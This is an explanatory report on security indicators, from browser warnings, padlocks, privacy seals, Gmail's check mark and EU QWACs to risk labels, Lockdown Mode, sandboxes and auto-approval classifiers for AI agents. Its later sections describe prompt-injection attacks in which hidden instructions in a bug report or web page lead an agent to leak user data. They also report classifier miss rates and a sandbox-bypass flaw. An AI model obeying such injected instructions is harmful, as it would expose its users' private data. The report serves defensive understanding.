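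Felt and colleagues were disappointed because they had wanted people to understand the danger and regarded obedience as second best. They also worried that some users might not find the hidden link and would switch to another browser, but they watched Chrome's help pages for complaints about this and found none.

The result is still useful to browser makers because an active warning can change what people do without first teaching them how certificates work. No version of the padlock or the EV badge managed that. But people who obey a warning without understanding it will obey a false alarm just as readily, and Felt and colleagues could not tell which of their warnings concerned real attacks.

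These experiments are over ten years old and concern other warnings, so they do not predict how many people will turn back at the HTTP prompt. The rate could easily be lower than in 2014, because Chrome's prompt, as Thompson and colleagues showed it in 2025, displays the option to continue in plain view. Most of the sites that trigger it will also be old or neglected, with no attacker involved, so continuing is usually a reasonable choice.

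### When the absence of a warning looks like approval

Marking the bad items in a set can make the unmarked ones look good. Google wanted this effect, and wrote in 2018 that its goal was a browser in which "the default unmarked state is secure". But people may infer too much from a missing warning.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*, published in 2020. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and another saw some of the false headlines with a tag saying fact-checkers disputed them. The tags made people believe the tagged headlines somewhat less. But the group that saw tags rated the untagged headlines as more accurate than the group that saw no warnings did.

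The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had tags, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines had tags, the figure fell to 16.1% for tagged false headlines and rose to 36.2% for untagged ones. At these rates, tags reduce total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about a third of them (6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4) = 32%), assuming the rise for untagged headlines is the same at any level of coverage.

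The people in these experiments were responding reasonably. An untagged headline may have passed a check or may never have been checked, and Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that someone who cannot tell which should raise her estimate of its accuracy a little. They also found that marking some true headlines as verified by fact-checkers remedied the problem. Untagged headlines were then more obviously unchecked, and people would have shared only 26.9% of the untagged false headlines.

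Chrome's "Not secure" label covers practically every HTTP page that stays on the screen, so a visitor who sees no label can correctly infer that the connection is encrypted. But the missing label is weak evidence that the site is honest, just as the padlock was, because an unmarked address bar appears on the same pages that used to show the padlock, including phishing pages.

People did not seem to draw that inference in 2021. In the plant shop survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, respondents who saw no icon were less willing to order than those who saw a padlock. But the respondents had grown up with the padlock and may have read its absence as a fault. People who start using the web now won't see a padlock in Chrome's address bar, and might come to read an unmarked page as Google intended, or with more trust.

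Phishing warnings are closer to the headline experiment, because no list contains every phishing site. A visitor who sees no warning cannot tell whether Google has examined the page or has never come across it. Browsers also cannot use the remedy from that experiment, because they cannot verify that a site is honest.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Participants in the study by Alsharnouby and colleagues missed 47% of phishing sites when they were looking for them, so suppose that 100 phishing pages without warnings, each seen by one visitor, would deceive 47 people. Now suppose the browser warns about 80 of the pages and 18% of visitors continue past the warning, as in Chrome in 2013. In the worst case, everybody who continues is deceived, and so is everybody who reaches one of the 20 pages without a warning. That makes about 34 victims, still fewer than 47. If the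 browser warned about only 50 of the pages, there would be 59 victims in the worst case. The warnings would have to cover more than about 65% of the pages to be sure of reducing the number of victims.

Real visitors would not trust every unmarked page, so warnings with lower coverage can also be worthwhile. But the calculation suggests that the problem shrinks as coverage grows, which supports Chrome's new warning about suspicious sites. Adding a second grade of warning may also lead visitors to see a page with neither warning as having the highest of three safety ratings.

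Jackson and colleagues came close to testing the effect in a browser in 2006. People who had read about Internet Explorer's phishing filter tended to trust pages that showed no warning, which is consistent with the objection, but the experiment was small and could not isolate the effect. The large field studies by Akhawe and Felt and later by the Chrome team did not test it, because they recorded what people did only when a warning appeared.

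Google could test whether the absence of a warning reassures users. It could first give the suspicious-site warning to a random subset of its users, wait for its lists to catch up with new phishing sites, and then look back at the phishing pages that neither group was warned about. If the group with the extra warning had typed more passwords on those pages than the other group, the missing warning would have reassured them.

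## Reassuring marks that were kept or brought back

New positive indicators appeared elsewhere while Chrome was removing its own. Mozilla added one to Firefox in the release that removed the browser's EV badge, and Google added one to Gmail the same week it announced that Chrome would drop the padlock.

### Firefox's shield

Firefox 70, released in October 2019, added a shield to the address bar to represent Enhanced Tracking Protection. This feature restricts trackers (code that follows people from site to site) and cryptominers (code that uses a visitor's computer to generate digital currency). Mozilla said before the release that the shield would be grey when Firefox found nothing to block, purple when it was blocking something, and crossed out when the user had turned the protection off for that site.

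Websites cannot apply or pay for the shield. Firefox sets the shield's display based on the user's settings and what it finds on the page. Mozilla is the only organisation likely to profit, because the shield reminds people of a feature they might miss in another browser.

The shield was easier to defend than the EV badge because it described something Firefox had done. Mozilla's *70.0 Firefox Release* (2019) lists the protection as on by default on all platforms, so it worked for people who never looked at the icon. However, the shield didn't indicate whether a site was honest, so a fake bank page with no trackers would get the same grey shield as any other page without them.

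For more than six years the shield stood beside the padlock. Then, on 24 March 2026, Firefox 149 merged the two panels behind these icons into one, which Mozilla's *149.0 Firefox Release* (2026) calls the TrustPanel. The padlock disappeared and the shield took over its job. cbellini, in *SUMO Update for Desktop Address Bar Lock & Shield*, told Mozilla's help-page writers that all desktop users would get the new icon at once. Mozilla's *How do I tell if my connection to a website is secure?* explains its three forms:

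| Icon | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Shield with a check mark | The connection is encrypted, Firefox has reached the domain in the address bar, and tracking protection is on |
| Shield with an x | The user has turned off tracking protection for this site |
| Shield with a red line through it | The page uses plain HTTP, or its certificate has a problem |

Firefox 157 brought a general redesign later in the year. In November, Mozilla's *Firefox’s new design* (2026) described further changes to colours, tabs and toolbars, but none to the shield. In late 2026, then, Firefox's address bar shows a shield with a check mark on an ordinary encrypted page, while Chrome's shows a settings icon.

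Using one icon for both tracking protection and connection security causes trouble when only one of them is in place. A user who turns off tracking protection to fix a broken page sees an x, even though the connection may be encrypted. Making an insecure page look more trustworthy is a worse mistake, and Mozilla made it in a test version. *Mozilla's "Not Secure" shield loses its red slash* records that the icon for an insecure page lost its red line when the user turned tracking protection off. Mozilla corrected this.

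A check mark on a shield also suggests more safety than the padlock did. Venkat's *Firefox’s Unified Trust Panel Makes Site Security Easier to Understand* told readers that the shield lets them check "whether a site is safe", repeating the old misunderstanding of the padlock in an article about the icon itself. Mozilla's help page encourages this misunderstanding by suggesting that information about the connection and the site's owner should help people avoid malicious websites. A phishing site with a free certificate also gets the check mark. The legal name from an EV certificate, which might distinguish a legitimate site from a phishing site, is now two clicks away instead of one.

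### Gmail's blue check mark

In May 2023 Google began to put a blue check mark beside the names of some companies in Gmail. Morris (2023), in *Gmail gets on board the blue checkmark bandwagon*, described it as a way to warn people against scammers. According to Google's *Learn about verified emails*, the mark means that the sender has verified that it owns the email address and the brand logo. Several parties take part in awarding it:

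1. A certificate authority verifies that the company owns its logo and issues a Verified Mark Certificate.
2. The company publishes the logo under a standard called BIMI. It also publishes a DMARC policy, which tells mail providers what to do with messages that falsely use its domain.
3. When a message arrives, Gmail checks whether it really comes from the domain it names. DMARC accepts either of two proofs: the message came from a server on the domain's list of permitted senders (SPF), or it has a valid digital signature from the domain (DKIM).
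4. If everything passes, Gmail shows the logo and the check mark.

The sender gains a more prominent place in the inbox. In *Gmail now offers a new checkmark for emails* (2023), Entrust told companies that the scheme would promote their brand and help them stand out, and that it could also reduce forged email. Entrust sells the certificates, as it had sold EV certificates. It started work on them in June 2017, two years before Chrome dropped the EV badge, so it was not simply looking for a replacement.

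Less than a month after the launch, Chris Plummer, a security architect in New Hampshire, received a forged email with the check mark, which identified the sender as the delivery company UPS. He reported it to Google, which at first rejected the report with the words "won't fix - intended behavior", according to SC Magazine. After Plummer complained on Twitter, Google reversed its decision.

The weak point was the list of permitted servers. Many companies send email through a shared service and must list its servers, so another customer of the service may be able to send a forged message from a permitted server. Plummer traced his message through Office 365, Microsoft's shared mail service. CyberScoop reported that Google then tightened its rules to require the digital signature, which another customer cannot produce without the company's key.

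The damage seems to have been small. TechRadar's *Google fixes serious email authentication bug* found no sign that users were harmed, and relayed a report that the message contained nothing malicious. But Ian Carroll and James Burton had only demonstrated that a misleading EV certificate was possible, while this impostor got a false mark onto a real email within weeks. The mark also gave the forged email Gmail's assurance that the sender was genuine, which it would not have had before May 2023.

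Google fixed the check, but the mark still has the EV badge's weakness, because it protects a customer from an unmarked forgery only if she notices that the mark is missing.

### The European Union's rule on verified names

Mozilla and Google chose their own marks. The European Union has required browser makers to display one that several of them opposed.

The mark comes from a qualified website authentication certificate, or QWAC, which identifies who is behind a website. The provider that issues it must have "qualified" status, which a public authority in a member state grants and supervises. The site's operator pays for the certificate and gets a verified name once the provider has checked the owner's identity. *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, a commentary on the dispute, recounts Mozilla's objection that a QWAC was basically an EV certificate, which browsers had already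 tried.

QWACs date from the EU's original eIDAS regulation of 2014, which covers electronic identification and trust services. Article 45, as amended and in force since 20 May 2024, requires browser makers to recognise QWACs and display the identity data in a user-friendly manner (Better Regulation, *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication*). Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527 sets the technical standards and applies from 6 January 2027.

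The European Commission wanted people to be able to find out with high confidence which person or company was behind a website. It expected this to reduce fraud and increase trust in online business. Supporters of the rule also saw it as a matter of sovereignty, because a few large companies, mostly American, decided which certificates the world's browsers accepted and what certificate information users saw.

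Browser makers had two objections. The first was that showing a verified name in the browser does not protect people, and the 2019 Chrome experiment is good evidence for this. The second, which caused much more alarm, was about the encryption itself.

Any authority on a browser's list can sign a certificate for any domain. Browser makers therefore set strict conditions for joining the list and remove authorities that break them. The amendment seemed to let governments put authorities on the list and prevent browsers from taking them off. A government that controlled such an authority could obtain a certificate for harbourbank.example, place its own machine between the bank and a customer, and present the certificate to her browser. The domain and the signatures would match, so the browser would encrypt her password and send it to the government's machine.

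In May 2023 Mozilla warned that the planned Article 45 could weaken web security and make state surveillance easier, as Biometric Update's *Mozilla steps up its attack on revising EU’s eIDAS regulations* reported. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) argued that the text was ambiguous and that browsers' requirements for certificate authorities were in some respects stricter than the EU's. Security researchers also objected in open letters. According to Dikshit et al. (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, supporters of the article called these arguments disinformation and pointed out that browsers had already been accepting QWACs for years.

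That reply was only a partial answer. Browsers had been free to set their own conditions for those certificates, but the negotiated text ruled out any mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond the regulation's own (inza.blog, *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation*, 2023). A new Article 45a let browsers take precautions against a particular certificate or set of certificates, but only if they had substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. However, the final regulation's preamble leaves browser makers free to decide how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. This largely met the second objection, though a preamble is weaker than an article.

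The technical standards offer a cleaner solution by allowing a site to use two certificates. An ordinary certificate, from an authority on the browser's list, secures the connection, and a separate QWAC linked to it supplies the owner's name. A dishonest QWAC issuer could then put a false name on a site but could not use the QWAC to intercept traffic. The dispute over the lists continued, and Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, asked the Commission to state expressly that issuers of such QWACs did not have to belong to a browser maker's programme.

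Mozilla has complied before the 2027 deadline. Its *153.0 Firefox Release* (21 July 2026) states that Firefox now verifies and displays QWACs as the regulation requires. According to keeler's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*, the change did not affect Firefox for Android, but Firefox Focus, Mozilla's smaller privacy browser, had received its own QWAC display in version 150.

The phrase "user-friendly" doesn't specify where the name should appear or what should appear with it. Showing the name beside the web address would bring back the EV badge, with all its weaknesses. Showing it inside a panel might satisfy the rule, but hardly anyone would see it, as happened when Chrome moved the company name to Page Info. Companies in different member states can also have the same name, so without the country or registration number, users couldn't tell them apart, as with the two companies named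 Stripe.

Lindsay (2026), who founded a company that sells QWACs, concedes in *Who killed the EV cert?* that people are "really bad at noticing trust indicators". He hopes that the EU standard and the spread of AI agents will revive website identity. Software can at least check for a name every time, if somebody has told it which name to expect.

### Why doubtful sites bought privacy seals

A privacy seal is an image that a website displays to show that an outside organisation has approved how it handles personal data. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, a non-profit formed in 1996. Websites paid up to $7,000 a year for the seal, according to Datamation, which also reported the long-standing criticism that a site could qualify with any privacy policy, even a poor one.

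In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Harvard researcher Benjamin Edelman tested whether a TRUSTe seal was a sign of a trustworthy site. He took a major internet provider's list of more than 500,000 leading websites and looked up their safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

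The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore 39 to 1 without the TRUSTe seal (97.5 / 2.5) and about 17.5 to 1 with it (94.6 / 5.4). Most sites with the seal were trustworthy, but a visitor who saw it had reason to be slightly more suspicious. This made the seal more misleading than the padlock, which by 2021 had become almost useless as evidence of a site's honesty.

The difference could arise because shops and other commercial sites have more opportunities to mistreat visitors than, say, a page of railway timetables, and are also more likely to buy a seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications*, therefore compared only "complex" commercial sites with one another. The difference remained statistically significant and large enough to matter.

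Edelman blamed adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people its maker least wants. TRUSTe did little to check whether sites deserved trust before awarding them seals, so a bad site could get one about as easily as a good site and had more to gain from it.

Suppose a seal costs $7,000 a year. A famous bookshop would earn only $2,000 more with it, because customers already trust the shop, so it doesn't apply. Two unknown shops, one honest and one that secretly sells its customers' addresses, would each earn $20,000 more. If the issuer asks only for a written policy, both get the seal. Sites with seals are then less trustworthy on average than sites without, because they include the dishonest shop but not the famous one. If the issuer checks what happens to the addresses, the dishonest shop would have to stop selling them, losing, say, $30,000 to gain $20,000, so only the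 honest unknown shop applies.

The plant shop survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues supports one step of this argument. The padlock made people much more willing to order, so a reassuring mark can evidently help an unknown shop a lot.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It replied that its process was rigorous, that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every site it certified had to change something first. These figures are consistent with his. Out of 100 applicants, 12 would fail, and if 5.4% of the other 88 were untrustworthy, about 5 untrustworthy sites would get seals. The share of untrustworthy applicants would then be about 17% if all 12 that failed were untrustworthy too, or about 5% if failing had nothing to do with trustworthiness. Both rates are at least twice the rate among sites that never had a seal, as adverse selection predicts.

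TRUSTe made a better point when it described its standards as privacy standards. A site can keep every promise in its privacy policy and still be unsafe in ways that SiteAdvisor would mark down. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But visitors could hardly be expected to know that a trust seal covered only privacy, and Edelman thought most users would side with SiteAdvisor if the two disagreed.

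Edelman found that certification by BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value, though not much. A later version of the paper, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), extended the argument to search engines. Advertisements in search results tended to lead to less safe sites than the ordinary results beside them, although people may take a search engine's choice of advertisements as an endorsement.

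### What positive marks can do

The difference between the two seals is the best evidence that a positive mark can reward careful operators. This works only if the mark is harder for careless operators to get than for careful ones. Gmail's check mark meets this condition fairly well, because a company must protect its domain with DMARC to get it. DMARC helps mail systems detect forged messages, including those sent to people who have never noticed a check mark. The mark appeals partly to senders' vanity, but it gives them a reason to adopt a useful protection. It is unclear how many companies adopted DMARC to get the mark, and Entrust claimed only that the scheme could "potentially" reduce forgery.

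Positive marks may also help people who know what to look for. The evidence comes from tests of prototype notices by Stojmenovic, Spero and colleagues, and from Leo Grove's advice to his neighbour. Both involve people who had stopped to think about whether a site was genuine. A verified name may be even more useful after a purchase goes wrong, when a customer wants to know which company to complain to or sue.

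Experts are a poor guide to how much everyone else would benefit. Plummer recognized the UPS message as fake despite its check mark because he could trace the message's route, while an ordinary recipient had only the mark to go by.

The third advantage is liability, which a warning label cannot easily provide. The law can make an organisation pay for vouching for somebody carelessly. Article 13 of the eIDAS regulation makes trust service providers liable for damage they cause, intentionally or negligently, by breaking its rules. The victim normally has to prove the intent or negligence, but if the provider is qualified, the law presumes it and the provider has to prove otherwise. Providers can limit their liability by telling customers in advance about limits on the use of their services.

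This gives a QWAC's issuer a stronger reason to check its customers than TRUSTe's business model did, though so far the argument rests on the text of the law. The issuer's liability is also limited. If a provider carelessly gave the fraudster at harbour-bank.example a certificate in the real bank's name, a bank customer who lost money might have a claim against the provider. If the fraudster registered a company and the provider checked it properly, the certificate would be correct and the provider would owe her nothing. If he used only a free domain-validated certificate, no qualified provider would have vouched for him.

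## Risk labels, "protected" badges and safe modes on AI agents

A browser displays a page and leaves the next step to its user, whereas an AI agent takes many steps itself through its tools. The language model that controls the agent receives its user's request and whatever the tools bring back as one stream of text, and it can mistake a stranger's words for its user's. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or email. An agent that reads them may carry them out against its user's interests. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example. A programmer asks Codex to fix a fault reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report includes a command that supposedly reproduces the fault, and when Codex runs it, the command also sends the note describing the programmer's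 latest change to the attacker's server.

Every connection in that example could have had a valid certificate. GitHub is a genuine site, and Codex went where the programmer sent it. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three capabilities that make such a theft possible: the agent can reach private data, read text from strangers, and send data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails, though an injected instruction may still do other damage. Agent makers have responded partly by removing some of these capabilities and partly by labelling those that remain.

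### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI announced two measures against prompt injection on 13 February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The simpler one is an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI puts on a few existing features that involve network access in ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label means that a feature brings risks, most often of prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

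The label is a passive negative indicator, since the user can ignore it. Its icon is an exclamation mark inside a shield, but two other companies use a shield to reassure users. Firefox shows one with a check mark on ordinary encrypted pages, and Microsoft uses a green one for data protection in its Copilot chatbot.

OpenAI illustrates the label with the settings screen for Codex's internet access. When Codex works on OpenAI's computers, it has no internet access by default once the setup scripts have finished. The programmer can turn access on in the settings screen, where the label appears with an explanation of what will change, what risks may follow and when access is appropriate. To choose which domains Codex may reach, she can start from an empty list, take a preset list of about 70 sites that programmers commonly download from, or allow the whole web. For more protection, she can block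 the kinds of request that normally send data and allow only those that normally fetch it.

These controls protect users more than the label does. The preset list includes github.com, so Codex could still read the malicious bug report in OpenAI's example. But the attacker's server is not on the list, so the command would fail to send the data it had taken. A programmer who allows only two documentation sites therefore runs much less risk than one who allows everything, although the label is the same for both.

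OpenAI also uses the label for a legal purpose, to give notice that it promises less than usual. It offers the labelled features outside its standard representations and warranties, and tells users to turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. By contrast, under the EU's rules, a provider that carelessly vouches for a website's owner may have to pay for the damage.

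OpenAI says it will remove a label once it determines that better security has "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". Its announcement set no threshold for this, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. Chrome can leave encrypted pages unmarked because it can test each connection as the page loads, but OpenAI has no comparable test for whether a feature will resist new attacks.

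Users also cannot tell from a missing label whether OpenAI has reduced a feature's risks or never considered them high enough to mention. Because the labels concern network features, they don't cover every place an injected instruction might appear. OpenAI warns elsewhere that one could arrive in a file the user uploads.

### Lockdown Mode

The other measure takes features away. Lockdown Mode is a deterministic restriction, meaning that ordinary software enforces the limit whatever the model decides. An attacker may convince ChatGPT that it ought to open a particular web page, but ChatGPT still cannot open it if the software has switched live browsing off. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the effects:

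| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can upload them and, where available, generate them |
| Deep research, which compiles reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
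| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel | Users cannot let it use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but can work on files that users upload |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | The mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes to data in them, where these conflict with its protections |

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages because a request for a live page can itself carry data. Suppose a customer uploads her bank statement and asks ChatGPT to find a better savings account. One of the pages it reads contains hidden instructions to open an address on the attacker's site with her balance written into it. With live browsing, the attacker receives the balance as soon as the request arrives, even if the page is blank. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT looks for the page among OpenAI's stored copies, and no request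 leaves OpenAI's network. Even if the model follows the hidden instructions, the balance doesn't reach the attacker by that route.

In Willison's terms, the mode mostly removes the way for data to get out. He wrote that it "looks really good to me". His opinion carries some weight because he is outside the company, but he was commenting on the design and did not report testing it.

OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT in a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. The savings page could, for example, contain an instruction to recommend one particular bank. Data can still leave through apps that remain connected, combinations of features that OpenAI did not foresee, or undiscovered techniques, so OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents data theft. The mode also doesn't change Codex's network access, ChatGPT's memory, or whether OpenAI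 may use conversations to improve its models.

Connected apps are the largest gap in company accounts, where Lockdown Mode does not disable them automatically. An administrator decides which apps, and which actions within them, members in Lockdown Mode may use. OpenAI advises against allowing any app the administrator doesn't trust. It also advises against allowing actions that change something, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. For instance, if ChatGPT could post comments on a public customer forum, injected instructions might make it publish a confidential figure there. Employees at different companies can therefore have quite different protection in Lockdown Mode.

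OpenAI first offered the mode only on its plans for large organisations, schools, teachers and healthcare. It intended the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it. On 4 June 2026 it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones according to Willison, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. These users turn the mode on under "Security" in their settings.

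On the web, the words "LOCKDOWN MODE" then appear in the box where the user types. The label is a positive indicator, but it reflects a setting in OpenAI's own software, whereas the padlock depends on a certificate that a stranger can obtain. Users can also click the label to turn the mode off for that one chat, so someone who needs a live web page can keep the protection elsewhere.

### Copilot's green shield

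Microsoft's "Protected" badge mainly concerns what the company does with its customers' data. When Microsoft introduced "commercial data protection" for people using Copilot through their employers, it said they would see the badge beside their profile icon. The badge represented Microsoft's promise that it did not save prompts and responses or use them to train the underlying models, and that its staff could not view them.

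Microsoft (2024) told administrators that it would replace the word "Protected" with a green shield and, in the same update, add a disclaimer about the accuracy of AI. In September 2024 Copilot moved to different terms, "enterprise data protection", and Microsoft's notice of that change described the new mark as the outline of a shield, no longer green. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* now describes a green shield again, beside the "New Chat" button.

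The change of terms mattered more than the change of colour. Microsoft now logs prompts and responses and tells users that their IT administrator can view the logs. This isn't necessarily worse, since an employer may need such records for an audit. But an employee who learned in early 2024 that the green shield meant nobody kept her conversations would now be wrong, and she couldn't tell from the shield.

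Under the current terms, Microsoft treats prompts and responses much as it treats a business customer's emails and files. It encrypts them in storage and in transit, keeps each organisation's data separate, applies the organisation's access permissions, and does not train its foundation models on them. These commitments are substantial, and some bind Microsoft by contract where no software could enforce them. For example, a user cannot observe what Microsoft trains a model on.

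Web searches fall under different terms. If a user asks Copilot Chat to summarise the finances of Fabrikam, a fictional company that her employer may want to buy, Copilot sends Bing a query such as "Fabrikam financials". The query omits her name, her organisation and normally most of her prompt, though Copilot may send a very short prompt whole. Microsoft handles these queries under its general services agreement, as an independent data controller, and its commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU does not cover them. Microsoft adds some contractual protections, but the queries do not have all the protection that the shield denotes for the prompt.

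The shield also does not mean that an answer is correct or that an agent's action is wise. Microsoft says its protection helps guard against prompt injection, but gives no measure of how well it works. For agents inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, it tells users to check each agent's privacy statement and terms of use for how the agent handles their organisation's data. The shield covers the chat service, and an agent may have a different operator.

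The shield still has one practical use, which is to show people at a glance whether they are using their work account before they paste in a confidential document. Marquette University's *What is Enterprise Data Protection (EDP)?* tells staff and students that copilot.microsoft.com is the most important place to look for the shield, because people can use that page without signing in.

Other advice overstates what the shield means. The University of Manitoba's *Copilot data security at UM* tells staff to "confirm your data is secure" by looking for the shield, which indicates only that certain terms apply. The shield has also been missing when the protection was on. In May 2024, annetoal (2024) noted in *Work mode and Commercial Data Protection* that it was absent in Copilot's "Work" mode. Another user replied that the protection was always on by default for people signed in with a work account,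 except in government and education. Chrome on Windows had earlier failed to show PayPal's customers the site's EV badge, although its certificate was valid.

### Sandboxes, automatic approval and "secure mode"

Coding agents can delete files or publish secrets, so their makers offer modes that limit what an agent may do without asking. These modes rely on two kinds of protection, often in the same product. A sandbox deterministically restricts a program to certain files and network connections. An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that checks a proposed action and allows or blocks it.

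On a programmer's own computer, Codex uses a sandbox that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that by default Codex can change files only in the current project and has no network access. To go beyond these limits, Codex asks the user or can send the request to an automatic reviewer. The reviewer sees only requests that would otherwise need approval, so anything Codex does inside the sandbox goes ahead without review.

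OpenAI's names for these settings also act as labels. It lists a read-only setting under "Safe read-only browsing" and puts the "Elevated Risk" badge on "Dangerous full access", which removes both the sandbox and the approvals. "Safe" fairly describes what Codex can do in the read-only setting, because it must ask before it edits a file, runs a command or uses the network, but the word doesn't cover what Codex reads. Codex normally searches a stored index of the web, which reduces its exposure to malicious instructions on live pages, but OpenAI warns users to treat even those results as untrusted.

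A sandbox also covers only what runs inside it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on files and network access. Anthropic argues that each limit needs the other, because an agent with free network access could send out private keys, while one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. But the sandbox confines only the shell commands that Claude Code runs. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's file tools and add-on servers run outside it, and that users who want to confine the whole program have to put it in a container or a virtual machine. Someone who sees "sandboxed" on a settings screen could easily assume that the whole program is already confined.

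Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* contrasts auto mode with Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

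Anthropic launched auto mode as an optional preview for people who wanted fewer interruptions, and in *Auto mode for Claude Code* it still recommended using the mode in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Most new users would then get auto mode without choosing it.

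Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Each tester saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

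The comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage somewhat, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Customers in the 2007 bank study behaved more securely with their own accounts than with borrowed ones. But Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests, and the gap in the study is so large that the testers' lack of personal risk is unlikely to account for all of it. The classifier's reliability is a separate question from whether people review requests carefully enough to be a useful safeguard. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

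Other tests give different error rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier it missed 7% of them, down from 12%. Anthropic warns that this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, because the attacks were unusually malicious. Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each:

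| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with any of three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The zero is mostly due to the Claude models themselves, which resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, as the row below it shows. Auto mode had only about one successful attack in 1,100 left to stop. The fall from 19.03% to 5.83% is more informative about protective modes in general, but full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the fall cannot all be attributed to the reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

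In its October update, Anthropic summarized auto mode as "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". More precisely, the actions that go ahead are those the classifier considers safe. Anthropic acknowledges this later in the update, saying that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A company that needs a firmer limit can have its administrators forbid particular actions with fixed rules. According to Anthropic's reference for auto mode, Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier, and nobody below the administrators can override them. The classifier's own rules are written in ordinary prose, and a user's explicit request or a developer's exception can override some of them. Fixed rules apply regardless of the model's judgment, but only to commands that match their wording, and a programmer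 who writes a rule may not think of every way to write the same command.

A mode with a reassuring name can have a flaw even when it enforces a deterministic restriction. Google's coding tool Antigravity has a "secure mode", its highest security setting, which runs commands in a sandbox, limits network access and stops the agent from writing code outside its working folder. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that researchers at Pillar Security found a flaw that let an attacker bypass this mode, and that Google fixed it before they published their findings.

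### "Verified" and scanned add-ons

Agents gain new abilities from add-ons, most of which are made by other companies or volunteers. Users have to decide whom to trust, much as they do with unfamiliar websites, and the companies that run add-on catalogues have begun to label the add-ons they have checked.

Anthropic sorts Claude's connectors, which link it to outside services, into three groups. "Verified" connectors have a check mark. "Community" connectors have passed a screening but not a detailed review, and "Custom" connectors, which users add themselves, have had no review. To verify a connector, Anthropic tests whether each of its tools works and checks whether it meets the company's directory policy at the time. Anthropic says this "isn't a security audit".

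Developers cannot apply for the check mark. Anthropic scans every submission automatically and lists it as a Community connector by default. It may then select connectors that seem especially useful to Claude's users for the closer review. This avoids part of the problem with privacy seals, which dubious websites had the strongest reason to buy. But a missing check mark may reflect low popularity as much as low quality.

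Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools can do as much as those of any other connector with the same permissions, although the label affects some features of how the connector is displayed inside Claude. Before the user connects it, Claude displays a reminder that the connector has not had a detailed review.

Anthropic also uses the word "Verified" for plugins, which bundle several add-ons into a single download. Anthropic says this badge means an additional review for quality and safety, but it describes the connector badge in terms of quality and compatibility. A user who learns the word's meaning in one catalogue may expect too much of it in the other.

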